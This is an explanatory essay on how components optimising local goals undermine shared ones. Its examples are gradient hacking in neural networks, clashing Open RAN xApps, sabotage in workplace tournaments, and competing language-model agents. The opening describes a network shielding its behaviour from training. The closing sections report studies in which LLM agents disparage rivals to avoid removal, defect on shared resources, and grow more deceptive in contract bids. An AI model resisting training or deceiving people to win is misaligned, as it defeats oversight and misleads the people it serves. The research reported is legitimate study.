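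Another commenter objected that training could still change the part of the network that combines the alarms. The first commenter replied that each alarm might cause the failure by a separate route. In a network that tells cats from dogs, one alarm could falsely signal whiskers and the other a cat's eyes. Rounding in the computer might also keep the alarms fully on. They claimed only that such a mechanism could exist, and did not expect training to produce it by chance. A very capable network would have to design it, and nobody in the discussion explained how a network's reasoning could set its own weights to the necessary values.

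Attempts to build an example have also failed. One commenter trained a network to mistake one handwritten digit for another while keeping the slopes that would correct the mistake at zero. Further training on correct examples still fixed the mistake, though the commenter had not tried very hard to prevent this. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises an attempt by members of the research group's online community to build an example by hand. They found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

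Hubinger describes a network creating a ridge in the "loss landscape", the surface that shows the loss for every setting of the weights. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* argues that the idea of a network changing this landscape is confused. If the training data are fixed, the loss for each setting of the weights is fixed too. A network can only be at a point where the slopes happen to protect it.

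Gradient hacking is more plausible when the training data aren't fixed. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions help determine what it learns from. An agent that never enters a certain room gets no training on how it would behave there, so that behaviour can survive. One of Hubinger's critics thought a model was much more likely to avoid situations that might change its objective, but didn't count this as gradient hacking. A design can also protect behaviour from training if it blocks gradients from reaching some weights or limits the size of the gradients. Engineers know where they have done this and can check those places first.

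The argument against lasting self-protection is stronger when the training data is fixed, although a part that training erodes only slowly might survive to the end. Hubinger's remedy is to inspect the network throughout training, because a model that predicted a single inspection at the end might have removed the evidence by then.

### When there is more than one loss

A network that learns several tasks has a separate loss for each, and the tasks may need different values of the same weight. Suppose task A has the loss (w − 1)² and task B has the loss (w + 1)². At w = 0, a small increase in w reduces A's loss, while an equal decrease reduces B's loss by the same amount. This is a *gradient conflict*. If training minimises the sum of the losses, w stays at 0 and each task has a loss of 1. Giving each task its own weight would reduce both losses to 0 but make the network larger.

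The designer can also favour one task. If A's loss counts nine times as much as B's, w settles at 0.8, where A's loss is 0.04 and B's is 3.24. B does worse because the designer gave it less weight, even though no part of the network was trained to raise B's loss.

With more than one shared weight, there may be a better compromise. Suppose A would benefit most from moving two weights in the direction (1, 0), and B from moving them in the direction (−1, 2). The sum of these directions is (0, 2), which helps B and does nothing for A. In 2020, Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed *gradient surgery*, which removes from each direction the part that opposes the other. A's direction becomes (0.8, 0.4) and B's becomes (0, 2), for a total of (0.8, 2.4). This helps B as much as before and helps A too. Gradient surgery can't help when the directions are exactly opposite, as they are with the single weight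 w. Later comparisons found that a well-tuned sum of losses often does about as well as these specialised methods.

All these methods combine the losses before changing the weights. Suppose instead that each part of the network is trained only on its own loss. Let w be the sum of two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Training changes a only to reduce A's loss and b only to reduce B's. With a step size of 0.1, each step raises a by 0.2 and lowers b by 0.2. After 100 steps, a is 20 and b is −20, but w is still 0 and neither loss has fallen. If training had used the sum of the two losses, neither weight would have moved.

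## Mobile network controllers that undo each other's settings

Some mobile networks let separate programs adjust shared settings, with each program tuned on its own measure, much like the weights a and b. These networks follow an approach called *Open RAN*, which lets operators combine equipment and software from different companies. RAN stands for radio access network, the base stations that connect phones to the rest of the system. A controller runs small programs called *xApps*, which read measurements from the base stations and change their settings on timescales from 10 milliseconds to 1 second. One xApp might save energy, another might increase *throughput*, the amount of data delivered per second, and a third might reduce how often phones lose their connection during a *handover* from one base station to another.

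In *Conflict Management in the Near-RT-RIC of Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2023) point out that a company supplying a whole network could resolve clashes between the network's functions itself. But an Open RAN operator may combine xApps whose makers never tested them together and don't want to share data. Each xApp is a component with a local objective, while the operator's global objective is good service at a reasonable cost.

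### Three kinds of conflict

The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the specifications, distinguishes three kinds of conflict:

- *Direct*: two xApps set the same parameter to different values. For example, an energy saver lowers a base station's transmit power and a coverage xApp raises it.
- *Indirect*: two xApps set different parameters that affect the same result. One may tilt an antenna while another changes the *cell individual offset*, a correction to a base station's signal strength that helps decide when phones switch to it. Both move the boundary at which phones switch, so a new tilt can spoil a well-chosen offset.
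- *Implicit*: the parameters affect each other's results in a way that nobody has recorded. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes such a conflict between an energy saver and an xApp that balances traffic. If the energy saver cuts one base station's transmit power, for instance, phones may move to a neighbour that is already full.

Whether a conflict is indirect or implicit depends on what the operator knows. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *QACM*, note that engineers can treat an implicit conflict as an indirect one once they have detected it. *ZODIAC* (2026) uses "implicit" for cases where each xApp stays within a limit on its own but the xApps exceed it together, as when two xApps each use 60% of a base station's capacity.

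### A setting that never holds

Suppose a base station has 50 blocks of radio spectrum to share out, and two xApps control how many go to people watching video. They can get into a loop:

1. Video data is waiting, so the throughput xApp assigns 40 blocks.
2. The energy saver measures high usage and cuts the number to 5.
3. Data piles up again, so the throughput xApp goes back to 40.

If each setting lasts equally long, the video users get 22.5 blocks on average, too few to meet the throughput xApp's objective and too many to meet the energy saver's.

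Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) measured such a clash in *PACIFISTA*, using an emulator that reproduces radio conditions in part of Rome, with one base station and six users' devices. The throughput xApp alone delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second. The energy saver alone used about 5 of the 50 blocks. When both ran, throughput was about 50% lower than with the throughput xApp alone, and the network used more blocks than with the energy saver alone. The exact size of the throughput loss is uncertain, because Brach del Prever and colleagues elsewhere report a fall of about 32% for what they describe as the same pair.

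Unlike the xApps in the loop above, these didn't react to anything. Every quarter of a second, each drew a new allocation at random around its own fixed average. In another test, the researchers kept one xApp running and added a different one every two minutes. The further apart the two xApps' averages were, the more the allocation swung. Even a pair with similar averages reduced throughput by about 16%. The researchers did not compare these pairs with a steady allocation halfway between the two averages, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from the swings.

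The damage also depended on what users needed. The pair that did the most harm to video users had almost no effect on another group, which needed so little data that either allocation was enough.

The xApps in this experiment had no model of each other and gained nothing from each other's failures. In the terms of the staircase and kitchen example, λ was 0. Like the drivers in Braess's road network, they caused harm because each optimised its own measure in a shared system. An engineer would find no hostile behaviour in either program, and each would pass a test in which it ran alone.

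Brach del Prever and colleagues also examined three xApps trained by reinforcement learning with the same objective. One controlled how many blocks each group of users got, one controlled how each group's blocks were shared among its members, and one controlled both. The researchers compared the xApps' results by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. For video throughput, the gap between the xApp that controlled both settings and the one that controlled only the number of blocks was 0.14, while the gap between the xApp that controlled both and the one that controlled only sharing within groups was 0.46.

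They concluded that xApps with a shared goal conflict little. This fits the argument for aligned rewards, but the evidence is indirect because the comparison uses profiles of each xApp running alone. Two xApps that produce the same results alone could still change the settings at times that are bad for both.

### When opposite requests cancel

In *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) simulated a direct conflict in a network of 13 base stations and 117 phones. When a base station's weakest signal fell too low, a coverage xApp requested 1 decibel more transmit power. If an energy saver requested 1 decibel less in the same half-second, and the controller passed on both requests, the power did not change.

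The researchers compared three policies over 20 simulations. The first forwarded every request. The second gave the coverage xApp fixed priority, so the controller blocked the energy saver's cuts whenever the two clashed. The third, called *triage*, predicted signal strength before deciding what to do.

| Policy | Throughput (megabits per second) | Energy (joules) | Decisions with too weak a signal |
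|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on everything | 68.40 | 4,512.7 | 92.8% |
| Fixed priority | 76.80 | 4,425.6 | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.15 | 4,396.3 | 58.2% |

The results were worst on all three measures when the controller passed on everything. Even energy use was about 2% lower when the controller blocked the energy saver's cuts than when it let them through. Wadud and colleagues don't explain this result, but it shows that a component can do badly by its own measure when another keeps cancelling its changes.

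Triage lets both requests through if even a pessimistic forecast puts the signal above the minimum. If even an optimistic forecast is too low, it shrinks or blocks the power cut. If the minimum lies between the two forecasts, it delays the cut for up to two rounds and then treats it as unsafe. The safety margin was based on past forecasting errors and, at 3.36 decibels, covered about 95% of them.

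Wadud and colleagues report that triage made 30% fewer interventions than fixed priority, but that figure doesn't count delays. In the run they describe in detail, triage blocked or reduced 280 of 400 cuts and delayed another 101, leaving only 19 conflicts alone. The evidence that triage gets better results is stronger than the evidence that it interferes less.

### Priorities, screening and joint training

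Fixed priority is the simplest remedy. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) builds conflict detection and resolution into the controller. In simulation, this significantly improved network performance but slightly reduced reliability. When two xApps conflict, a priority rule always applies the higher-ranked one's setting, even if a small compromise would help the other a lot. An auction like Hayek's would also give the setting to one xApp at a time, though the winner could change.

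Another option is to avoid running badly matched xApps together. PACIFISTA tests each xApp in advance, scores each pair from 0 to 1 by how differently the two affect the network, and blocks pairs that score above a limit the operator chooses. One of the five random xApps could run alongside only one of the others with a limit of 0.25, but alongside three with a limit of 0.5. A strict limit therefore prevents conflicts but leaves useful xApps switched off.

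Training xApps jointly is meant to prevent conflicts between them. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues trained a power-control xApp and a spectrum-allocation xApp to exchange their intended actions and learn as a team. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, report that this gave higher throughput and fewer lost packets than running the xApps independently. They also describe a method that distils several xApps into a single controller.

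Both approaches give up some of what Open RAN was meant to provide. Team learning works only if vendors share data and design their xApps for it, and the coordination gets harder with each xApp added. A combined program can leave the operator dependent on one supplier again. Brach del Prever and colleagues add that a single algorithm for the whole network would have to choose among too many combinations of settings to work in real time.

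### Bargaining over one setting

A controller can also treat a disputed setting as something to bargain over. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains. Suppose a setting x, between 0 and 1, gives one module a gain of 10x and another a gain of 4(1 − x²). The sum of the gains is

10x + 4(1 − x²).

Its slope is 10 − 8x, which is positive all the way to x = 1. Maximising the sum therefore gives the first module 10 and the second nothing. The product is

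10x × 4(1 − x²) = 40(x − x³).

Its slope is 40(1 − 3x²), which is zero at x = 1/√3, or about 0.58. The first module then gains 5.8 and the second 2.7. The total falls from 10 to about 8.4, but both modules gain something.

At x = 0.58, a small increase in x would raise the first module's gain by the same percentage as it lowered the second's. Because the rule compares percentages, units don't affect it, which is useful when one xApp measures megabits and another measures joules. If a change of units made the second module's gains 100 times larger, the product would still be highest at 0.58, but the sum would be highest at about 0.01.

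The starting point does matter, because Nash's rule multiplies the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Suppose the second module would get 1 without an agreement. The product becomes 10x × (3 − 4x²), which is highest at x = 0.5, where the modules get 5 and 3.

A false report can have the same effect, so the rule needs truthful reports. If the second module would really get nothing without an agreement but understates its gain by 1 at every setting, the controller again chooses x = 0.5. This raises the second module's true gain from 2.7 to 3 and lowers the first module's from 5.8 to 5.

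The method Wadud and colleagues proposed in 2023 relies on such reports. The controller suggests a series of values for the disputed setting, and each xApp predicts its own performance at each value. The controller converts the predictions to a common scale and picks the value at which their product is largest. A mistaken forecast could shift the result as easily as a deliberately false one. If a vendor tuned its xApp's forecasts according to how well the xApp performed after bargaining, the tuning could favour pessimistic forecasts even if nobody intended it.

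The method also assumes that xApps don't communicate with each other or form groups, and that the controller can finish exchanging messages before the network needs a decision. The researchers tested it only on a theoretical example.

### Targets and blends

In 2024, Wadud and colleagues replaced the product with QACM, a rule based on targets. It penalises a setting for each xApp's shortfall from its target and favours settings that satisfy more xApps. They tested it in a simulation with two base stations and ten phones, where a coverage xApp set the transmit power to 40 dBm and an energy saver then set it to 6 dBm. Each extra 10 dBm means ten times as much power.

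With equal weights, QACM chose 15 dBm, which met the energy target exactly but left throughput 3% below its target. The Nash product gave 6 dBm, which left throughput 39% short. With 90% of the weight on coverage, QACM chose 16 dBm, while maximising a weighted sum gave 40 dBm.

The product rule's choice of an extreme is odd, since the rule is meant to avoid leaving one side with nothing. The scale may explain it, because QACM converts each measure to a score that usually lies between −3 and 3, and the product of two negative scores is positive. A setting that scores −2 for both xApps would have a product of 4 and beat one that scores 1.5 for both, with a product of 2.25. Nash's rule is meant for gains that aren't negative, so this comparison is weak evidence against it.

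QACM can also miss one xApp's target in order to meet the others, as it did in a theoretical example with three xApps. Inflated targets could also distort its choice, so the operator has to set them independently of the xApps' makers.

Almohammedi and colleagues avoid asking the xApps about their gains. Their controller takes one request for 10 dBm and another for 46 dBm and tries 21 evenly spaced values from one to the other in a simulated copy of the network, called a *digital twin*. It chooses the value that maximises

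throughput − w × transmit power in watts,

where the operator sets w according to how much energy matters. The midpoint of the two requests, 28 dBm, uses only about 0.6 watts, compared with 40 watts at the top of the range, so splitting the difference in dBm would strongly favour the energy saver. An xApp that exaggerated its request under this method would mainly widen the range of options.

The method depends on the accuracy of its digital twin. When the twin's figure for neighbouring base stations' power was wrong by 10 decibels, the settings it recommended scored on average 11.19 points below the best available. Almohammedi and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.55 points by comparing the twin's predictions with the network's actual results. If the error grew too large, the controller returned to the best setting it had already used. It did not average that setting with the twin's recommendation,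 because a value between the two could be worse than either.

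## Sabotage between employees ranked against each other

The xApps in a mobile network harm each other by accident, because none of them gains when another does badly. Two employees competing for one promotion do gain from each other's failures, and they can try to cause them. A firm uses pay to shape what its employees do, much as training uses a reward to shape a network. The firm's global objective is the value of what everyone produces, minus the costs. Each employee's local objective is their own pay, minus the effort of earning it.

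Economists call a contest for a fixed prize, such as a promotion, a *tournament*. In 1981, Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen argued that firms could use tournaments to motivate employees. Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) added that employees may damage each other's work to win.

### Two workers and one prize

Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, restate Lazear's model for two workers, i and j. The output of worker i is

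qᵢ = μᵢ − θⱼ + εᵢ,

where μᵢ is the worker's own effort, θⱼ is the rival's sabotage and εᵢ is luck. The worker with the higher output earns W₁ and the other earns W₂. Each worker chooses effort and sabotage to maximise

W₂ + P × (W₁ − W₂) − C(μᵢ, θᵢ),

where P is the chance of winning and C is what the effort and sabotage cost the worker. The cost of sabotage can include the trouble of hiding it and the risk of punishment.

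A worker should keep adding effort until the next unit costs as much as the prize gap, W₁ − W₂, multiplied by the resulting increase in the chance of winning. The same rule applies to sabotage. A unit of effort and a unit of sabotage improve the chance of winning equally because only the lead over the rival matters, as in the staircase and kitchen example when λ is 1.

Suppose each extra unit of lead adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, and the prize gap is $1,000. Another unit of either effort or sabotage is then worth $10 to the worker. If μ units of effort cost the worker μ²/2 dollars and θ units of sabotage cost θ² dollars, the next unit costs about μ dollars for effort and 2θ dollars for sabotage. Both workers therefore choose 10 units of effort and 5 of sabotage, and each produces 5 units of output on average. If the gap rises to $3,000, another unit of either is worth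 $30, so they choose 30 units of effort and 15 of sabotage, but each still has a 50% chance of winning.

Whether the firm benefits depends on costs as well as output. The firm has to pay workers enough to make up for their effort and sabotage, or they will leave. The table shows the result for each worker if a unit of output is worth $30.

| | Gap of $1,000 | Gap of $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of output | $150 | $450 |
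| Cost of effort | $50 | $450 |
| Cost of sabotage | $25 | $225 |
| What remains | $75 | −$225 |

If sabotage were impossible, the best gap would be $3,000, which would leave $450 per worker. With sabotage, the best gap is $1,000. This is the argument for *pay compression*, which means reducing differences in pay. Lazear concluded that some compression is efficient among workers whom the firm compares with each other, but acknowledged that it may disappoint the better workers.

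In this example the wider gap at least raises output. If sabotage cost less than effort, a wider gap would reduce output too.

### Hawks and doves

The damage from sabotage also depends on who competes with whom. Lazear considered *hawks*, for whom sabotage costs little, and *doves*, for whom it costs a lot. Suppose the workers above are doves, and sabotage costs a hawk only θ²/2. With a gap of $1,000, a hawk chooses 10 units of sabotage. Two hawks therefore cancel out all of each other's work, while two doves still produce 5 units each. In a mixed pair, the hawk produces 5 units and the dove produces none.

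If the gap stays the same, two hawks and two doves produce 10 units whether they are mixed or separated. But separating them lets the firm set a different gap for each group. It can keep the $1,000 gap for the doves and pay both hawks the same, which in this model stops both their sabotage and their effort. That leaves $150 from the four workers, compared with about $64 under the best gap for a mixed group.

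Hawks are hard to identify because they would gain by joining the more productive doves. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic literature, cites Lazear's finding that workers have no incentive to sort themselves into the contests designed for them. Firms can screen applicants, but the tests are far from perfect.

Tachibanaki and Takeuchi tried to identify hawks from a survey of 1,861 white-collar employees in five Japanese industries. If firms compress pay where hawks are common, the share of hawks in an industry should be negatively correlated with the variation in pay. The correlation was −0.51 for employees in their thirties but 0.71 for those in their forties. Five industries are too few to show whether firms do this. The questions also measured ambition, such as whether employees expected a promotion, and ambitious employees don't necessarily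 sabotage their colleagues.

### Wider gaps in the laboratory

Employees hide sabotage, so researchers have mostly studied it in laboratories, where they can record every choice. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, put 336 students into groups of one employer and three workers, and each group played 30 rounds. In every round, the employer chose the workers' total pay and how much more the winner would get than the two losers. Each worker then chose numbers that stood for effort and sabotage, both of which reduced that worker's own earnings. Effort raised the worker's own output, and each unit of sabotage took one unit from the output of each of the other two. A random number between −60 and 60 represented luck.

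The table compares the theory's predictions with the researchers' estimates. Each figure is the average change per worker compared with equal pay.

| Prize gap | Effort: predicted | Effort: estimated | Sabotage: predicted | Sabotage: estimated | Output: predicted | Output: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 7.1 | 4 | 4.4 | 6 | −1.5 |
| 96 | 28 | 13.4 | 8 | 5.3 | 12 | 2.8 |
| 144 | 42 | 17.6 | 12 | 6.4 | 18 | 4.9 |
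| 192 | 56 | 20.9 | 16 | 8.2 | 24 | 4.7 |

Effort and sabotage both rose with the gap, but less steeply than Lazear's model predicts. Effort fell further short of its prediction than sabotage did, so the widest gap raised output by less than 5 units instead of the predicted 24. The employers chose the gaps, and some may have been responding to how their workers had already behaved, so the estimates are less reliable than if the researchers had assigned the gaps at random.

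The model also wrongly predicts that workers on equal pay will choose no effort and no sabotage. When the instructions used neutral language, these workers chose about 25 units of effort and 6 of sabotage. Doubling total pay from 300 to 600 raised effort by about 9 units without changing sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch interpret this as workers returning the favour of higher pay through extra effort, which didn't reduce their chance of winning.

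In another version, the instructions referred to employers and employees and used the word "sabotage". Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1 units, though the evidence for this difference is fairly weak. Letting all four members of a group exchange messages had a larger effect, reducing sabotage to 4.4 and raising average output from 15.4 to 34.7. The groups often negotiated a high, equal wage in return for hard work, and employers chose equal pay in 60% of rounds, compared with 29% when nobody could talk. These agreements seem to have depended on the prospect of further rounds, because the effects of communication on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round.

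### Miscounting a rival's envelopes

A worker can also win by making a rival's work look worse than it is. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, tested this with 160 students, who worked in groups of eight for half an hour, printing real letters for the post and addressing the envelopes by hand. Afterwards, everyone counted the others' envelopes and rated their quality. A supervisor did the same, as did a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the result.

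Under the basic scheme, students earned a dollar per envelope, with deductions for poor quality. In the tournaments, the student with the best score also won $25. The score was based on the supervisor's assessment alone in one type of tournament, and on the average of the assessments by the supervisor and the seven rivals in the other.

| Scheme | Envelopes finished | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by the other students |
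|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 13.65 | 11.12 | 11.74 |
| Prize, supervisor judges | 14.78 | 12.29 | 11.34 |
| Prize, rivals also judge | 12.30 | 9.63 | 7.60 |

The prize raised output when the supervisor judged alone, but when rivals also judged, students produced less than they did with no prize. They rated their rivals' output about two envelopes lower than the letter carrier did, and mainly undercounted rivals who had produced more than they had. They typically reported a rival who was four envelopes ahead as three ahead, and in nine cases a judge reduced a rival's count to zero.

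Nobody could destroy an envelope, so the lost output was work that students had chosen not to do. Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to expected sabotage. When rivals judged, only 60% of students expected a correct count. Once the researchers adjusted for this expectation, the drop in output disappeared. However, they asked students what they had expected only at the end of the session, after the students had seen and judged everyone's output, so some answers may reflect how the session went rather than what students expected while they worked.

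Even where the tournament worked, it was expensive. The $25 prize produced about nine extra envelopes per group, adjusted for quality, at more than $3.50 each.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Much of the field evidence comes from sport, where referees record fouls. In the 1990s, Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two league points to three. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that teams then fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta compared these matches with the same teams' matches in a competition where the rewards had stayed the same, which makes a general change in playing style a less likely explanation. Carpenter and colleagues note that scoring showed no net change, as the theory allows when extra effort and extra sabotage cancel out. But fouls and defenders are only proxies for sabotage, and football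 teams are supposed to beat each other, whereas a firm wants all its employees to do well.

Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey surveyed Australian employees and found that workers helped each other less when promotion brought larger rewards. Harbring and Irlenbusch point out that such survey answers are hard to verify and may also reflect a firm's culture. The finding also doesn't show how often employees damage each other's work, because that is harder to excuse than withholding help.

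Microsoft is the best-known example of a company with this problem. Under Steve Ballmer, who became chief executive in 2000, it used *forced ranking*, in which managers grade employees against each other instead of against a fixed standard. Top-ranked employees received bonuses and promotions, while those at the bottom often feared for their jobs. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 2013 article by the journalist Will Oremus in which an engineer reported that "people responsible for features will openly sabotage other people's efforts". Employees also withheld information from colleagues to stop them from getting ahead in the rankings. Microsoft abandoned the system in November 2013.

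The engineer's account shows that at least one insider saw the behaviour that Lazear's model predicts. It doesn't show how common sabotage was, or whether another system would have reduced it. Oremus partly blames the ranking for Microsoft's decline, but a company of that size makes many other decisions that affect its success. A stronger test would compare similar teams in one company, some with ranking and some without.

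A system that threatens the people at the bottom may also change whom employees sabotage. The strongest rival is the obvious target when only the best worker gets a prize, but when everyone except the worst worker gets one, it makes more sense to sabotage someone weak, because pushing that person into last place protects everyone else.

### What firms gain from ranking

Ranking can remove the effects of luck that all workers share. Suppose two salespeople's results depend on effort, the state of the market and their own luck. If the market's effect has a standard deviation of 10 points and each person's luck has a standard deviation of 5, a salesperson's results vary by about 11.2 points for reasons outside their control. The difference between the two salespeople varies by only about 7.1 points, because the market affects both equally. Ranking them gives a clearer measure of effort and exposes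 their pay to less risk.

This works only when shared luck is large enough. If the market's standard deviation were 2, each salesperson's results would vary by about 5.4 points and the difference between their results would still vary by 7.1, so comparing them would add noise. Ranking may also be easier than measuring how much each person produced, because a manager needs to know only who did better.

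Tournaments can also make people work much harder. In *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply*, Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019) ran a field experiment in which a tournament prize raised working time and effort by more than 80% compared with no explicit financial incentive. But paying people by output worked about as well, as did a tournament with a smaller prize. The result is therefore stronger evidence for offering a reward than for making people compete for a large one.

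Some of the apparent effect of large prizes may come from who enters. In *Incentives versus Sorting in Tournaments*, students chose between tournaments with different prizes for the best result in an economics exam. A simple comparison of the tournaments suggested the prizes had increased effort, as earlier studies had found. When the researchers used their experimental design to remove the effect of students' choices, they found no evidence that taking part improved study effort or exam results.

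### Making sabotage less attractive

Instead of reducing a large prize, a firm can penalise sabotage or make it harder. Evidence from judo suggests that penalties matter. A 2009 rule change let competitors commit one minor offence without a penalty, and Chowdhury and Gürtler report that offences were then more frequent than at the 2007 world championships. For firms, Lazear suggested placing competitors in different locations, where they have fewer chances to interfere with each other.

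Sabotage also becomes riskier when the victim can identify the saboteur. In laboratory experiments, people retaliated against those who had sabotaged them, and this threat deterred sabotage. But if the first saboteur can retaliate in turn, the two may enter an arms race that destroys more than the original sabotage did.

Firms may benefit from hiding who is ahead. In experiments with three competitors, those leading before the final round suffered the most sabotage, and the prospect of being targeted discouraged early effort. Hiding the intermediate scores increased early effort. Hiding who is ahead is harder in a firm that promotes people repeatedly, because each promotion reveals who has done well.

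Adding competitors should also reduce sabotage, as it does in selection among many rivals, unless a single act harms them all. Harbring and Irlenbusch found almost no effect of group size in an earlier experiment, but each act of sabotage in that experiment harmed every rival. A firm can also consider outside candidates for a promotion, whom employees can outperform by working harder but have little chance to sabotage.

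Equal pay removes the monetary reason for sabotage. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2010) shows that committing to equal pay can benefit a team's owner even when members differ in ability and contribute different amounts. Without that commitment, a member might sabotage teammates to make the owner adopt a more favourable pay structure. But people may also care about rank for its own sake. Gary Charness and colleagues paid participants a fixed wage and told some of them how they ranked. This feedback improved performance when sabotage was impossible. When participants could pay to damage each other's results, some did so even though a higher rank earned them nothing. Effort also fell.

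## Language-model agents that share a task and compete for reward

Language models, like Charness's participants, can become combative even when winning earns them nothing, simply because their instructions, or *prompts*, describe a contest. An experimenter can also make language-model agents compete by copying the prompts of successful agents or by training the models' weights. An agent that attacks a rival because its prompt describes a fight to survive shows how it responds to instructions. Agents that change because of the results they get provide stronger evidence of conflict between components.

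### A debate that only one agent survives

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave the same question to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In each round, every model read all the earlier answers and wrote a new one. In the competitive version, the researchers used the prompt to describe the debate as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is another's loss. They told the agents that an evaluator would adopt only one agent's proposal, that the loser would be "removed from the platform", and that completing the task was the agents' first priority.

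The tasks were hard search questions with one correct answer, research proposals, and short persuasive essays on social issues. For the proposals and essays, a language model checked each claim against search results and scored it 0 if false, 0.5 if partly true and 1 if true. A second model rated every answer for boasting, attacks on others, alarmist language and flattery. The average of these four ratings is the *over-competition* score.

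In some debates, another language model acted as a "fair judge". After each round, it scored the answers on qualities such as clarity or feasibility and pointed out their weaknesses.

| | Ordinary debate | Competition | Competition with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
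| Proposals: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Competition made the agents more combative and their answers worse on every task, though the drop in search accuracy is small and may be due to chance. Ma and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks allow more of this behaviour because they have no right answer for the agents to converge on. In the essays, the share of debates that drifted from their topic rose from 14.7% to 80.7%.

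An agent could only make itself look better or its rivals look worse, like the students who undercounted each other's envelopes. It could not alter another agent's answer. The factual errors were in the agents' own work.

The fair judge reduced over-competition on every task and restored some of the lost factuality, but it halved search accuracy. Accuracy also fell in groups of ten models, from 0.23 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues think the judge made the agents converge too early and discouraged the guesses that a hard search needs. The judge's instructions may have contributed, since they asked it to score how confident an answer was without giving it the correct answer. The level of over-competition is therefore a poor measure of the quality of a group's work.

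When the judge always favoured one agent, the agents became more flattering. When the agents voted out the worst proposal in each round, over-competition in the essays fell to about 0.70, much as it did with the fair judge. The votes mostly removed models that also rank lower in public comparisons, so the agents seem to have voted largely on quality. But the voting became more strategic as the group shrank. A rating of how much agents disparaged a rival to save themselves rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third.

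Over-competition scores were lower with ten competing agents than with four on all three tasks, which fits the argument about selection among many rivals. However, several of the six added models were relatively restrained, which could also explain the difference.

Ma and colleagues also told each agent that it had lost the debate and asked it to reflect. The agents accepted their punishment at least 98% of the time in groups of four, but the same four models accepted it at most 8% of the time in groups of ten, which answered a more detailed questionnaire. The answers varied too much between the two setups to reveal much about a model's character.

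The prompt instructed the agents to compete, so the experiment shows how they respond to that instruction. It doesn't show that they would compete without it. Ma and colleagues write each agent's reward as a weighted sum of a score for doing the task well and a score for winning, but they didn't use that sum to train the agents. The prompt also introduced a contest, an evaluator and a threat at once, so it isn't clear which of them made the agents combative.

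### One agent with a script

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) deliberately built conflict into the simulations in *The Subtle Art of Defection*. Four agents share a resource, such as a lake where the fish recover if nobody takes too many, for up to 12 rounds. One agent follows a plan to exploit the others, for example by promising restraint and then overfishing. A separate procedure generates several plans, picks the one with the best combined score for payoff, persuasiveness, difficulty of detection and faithfulness to the intended behaviour, and revises it as the conversation develops.

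When all four agents used GPT-4.1-mini and cooperated, the resource always lasted 12 rounds. With one uncooperative agent, it always ran out sooner, after 5.2 rounds on average. The experiment measures how much damage one component can do, but not how often agents would defect without a script, because its uncooperative agents were scripted.

Some groups failed to preserve the resource even without a defector, so a collapse does not show that one of the agents was selfish. Cooperative agents using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model preserved the resource in only 20% of simulations. Groups using the much smaller Mistral-7B exhausted it after one round, with or without a defector.

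### Bids that become more deceptive

Agents can also rewrite their own prompts in response to what happens to them. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) made agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timetable, and a client chose between two bidders based on their claims. After one session, the agent reflected on the result and rewrote its instructions once. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor that could see the private profiles and identified false claims.

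The table shows the range across six models when nobody had told the agents whether they could deceive.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns containing a false claim | 36–64% | 48–78% |

The agents already made false claims in most sessions before they rewrote anything. The rewriting made these claims more frequent, and the agents won more often.

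Ying and colleagues call deception an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, biologists' term for one that no rare alternative can displace once a population has adopted it. Their experiment had no population in which strategies spread or died out, and a single rewrite can't show that a strategy is stable.

The evidence that deception beats honesty is also weaker than it looks. When Ying and colleagues told agents to reflect with honesty as a priority, Gemini won every contract. It was deceptive in fewer of its turns, but it made about 5.3 deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that reflected without guidance. The researchers interpret the higher number as more intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. By that definition, the agent told to prioritise honesty was still deceptive, so we can't infer from its success how a truthful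 bidder would have done.

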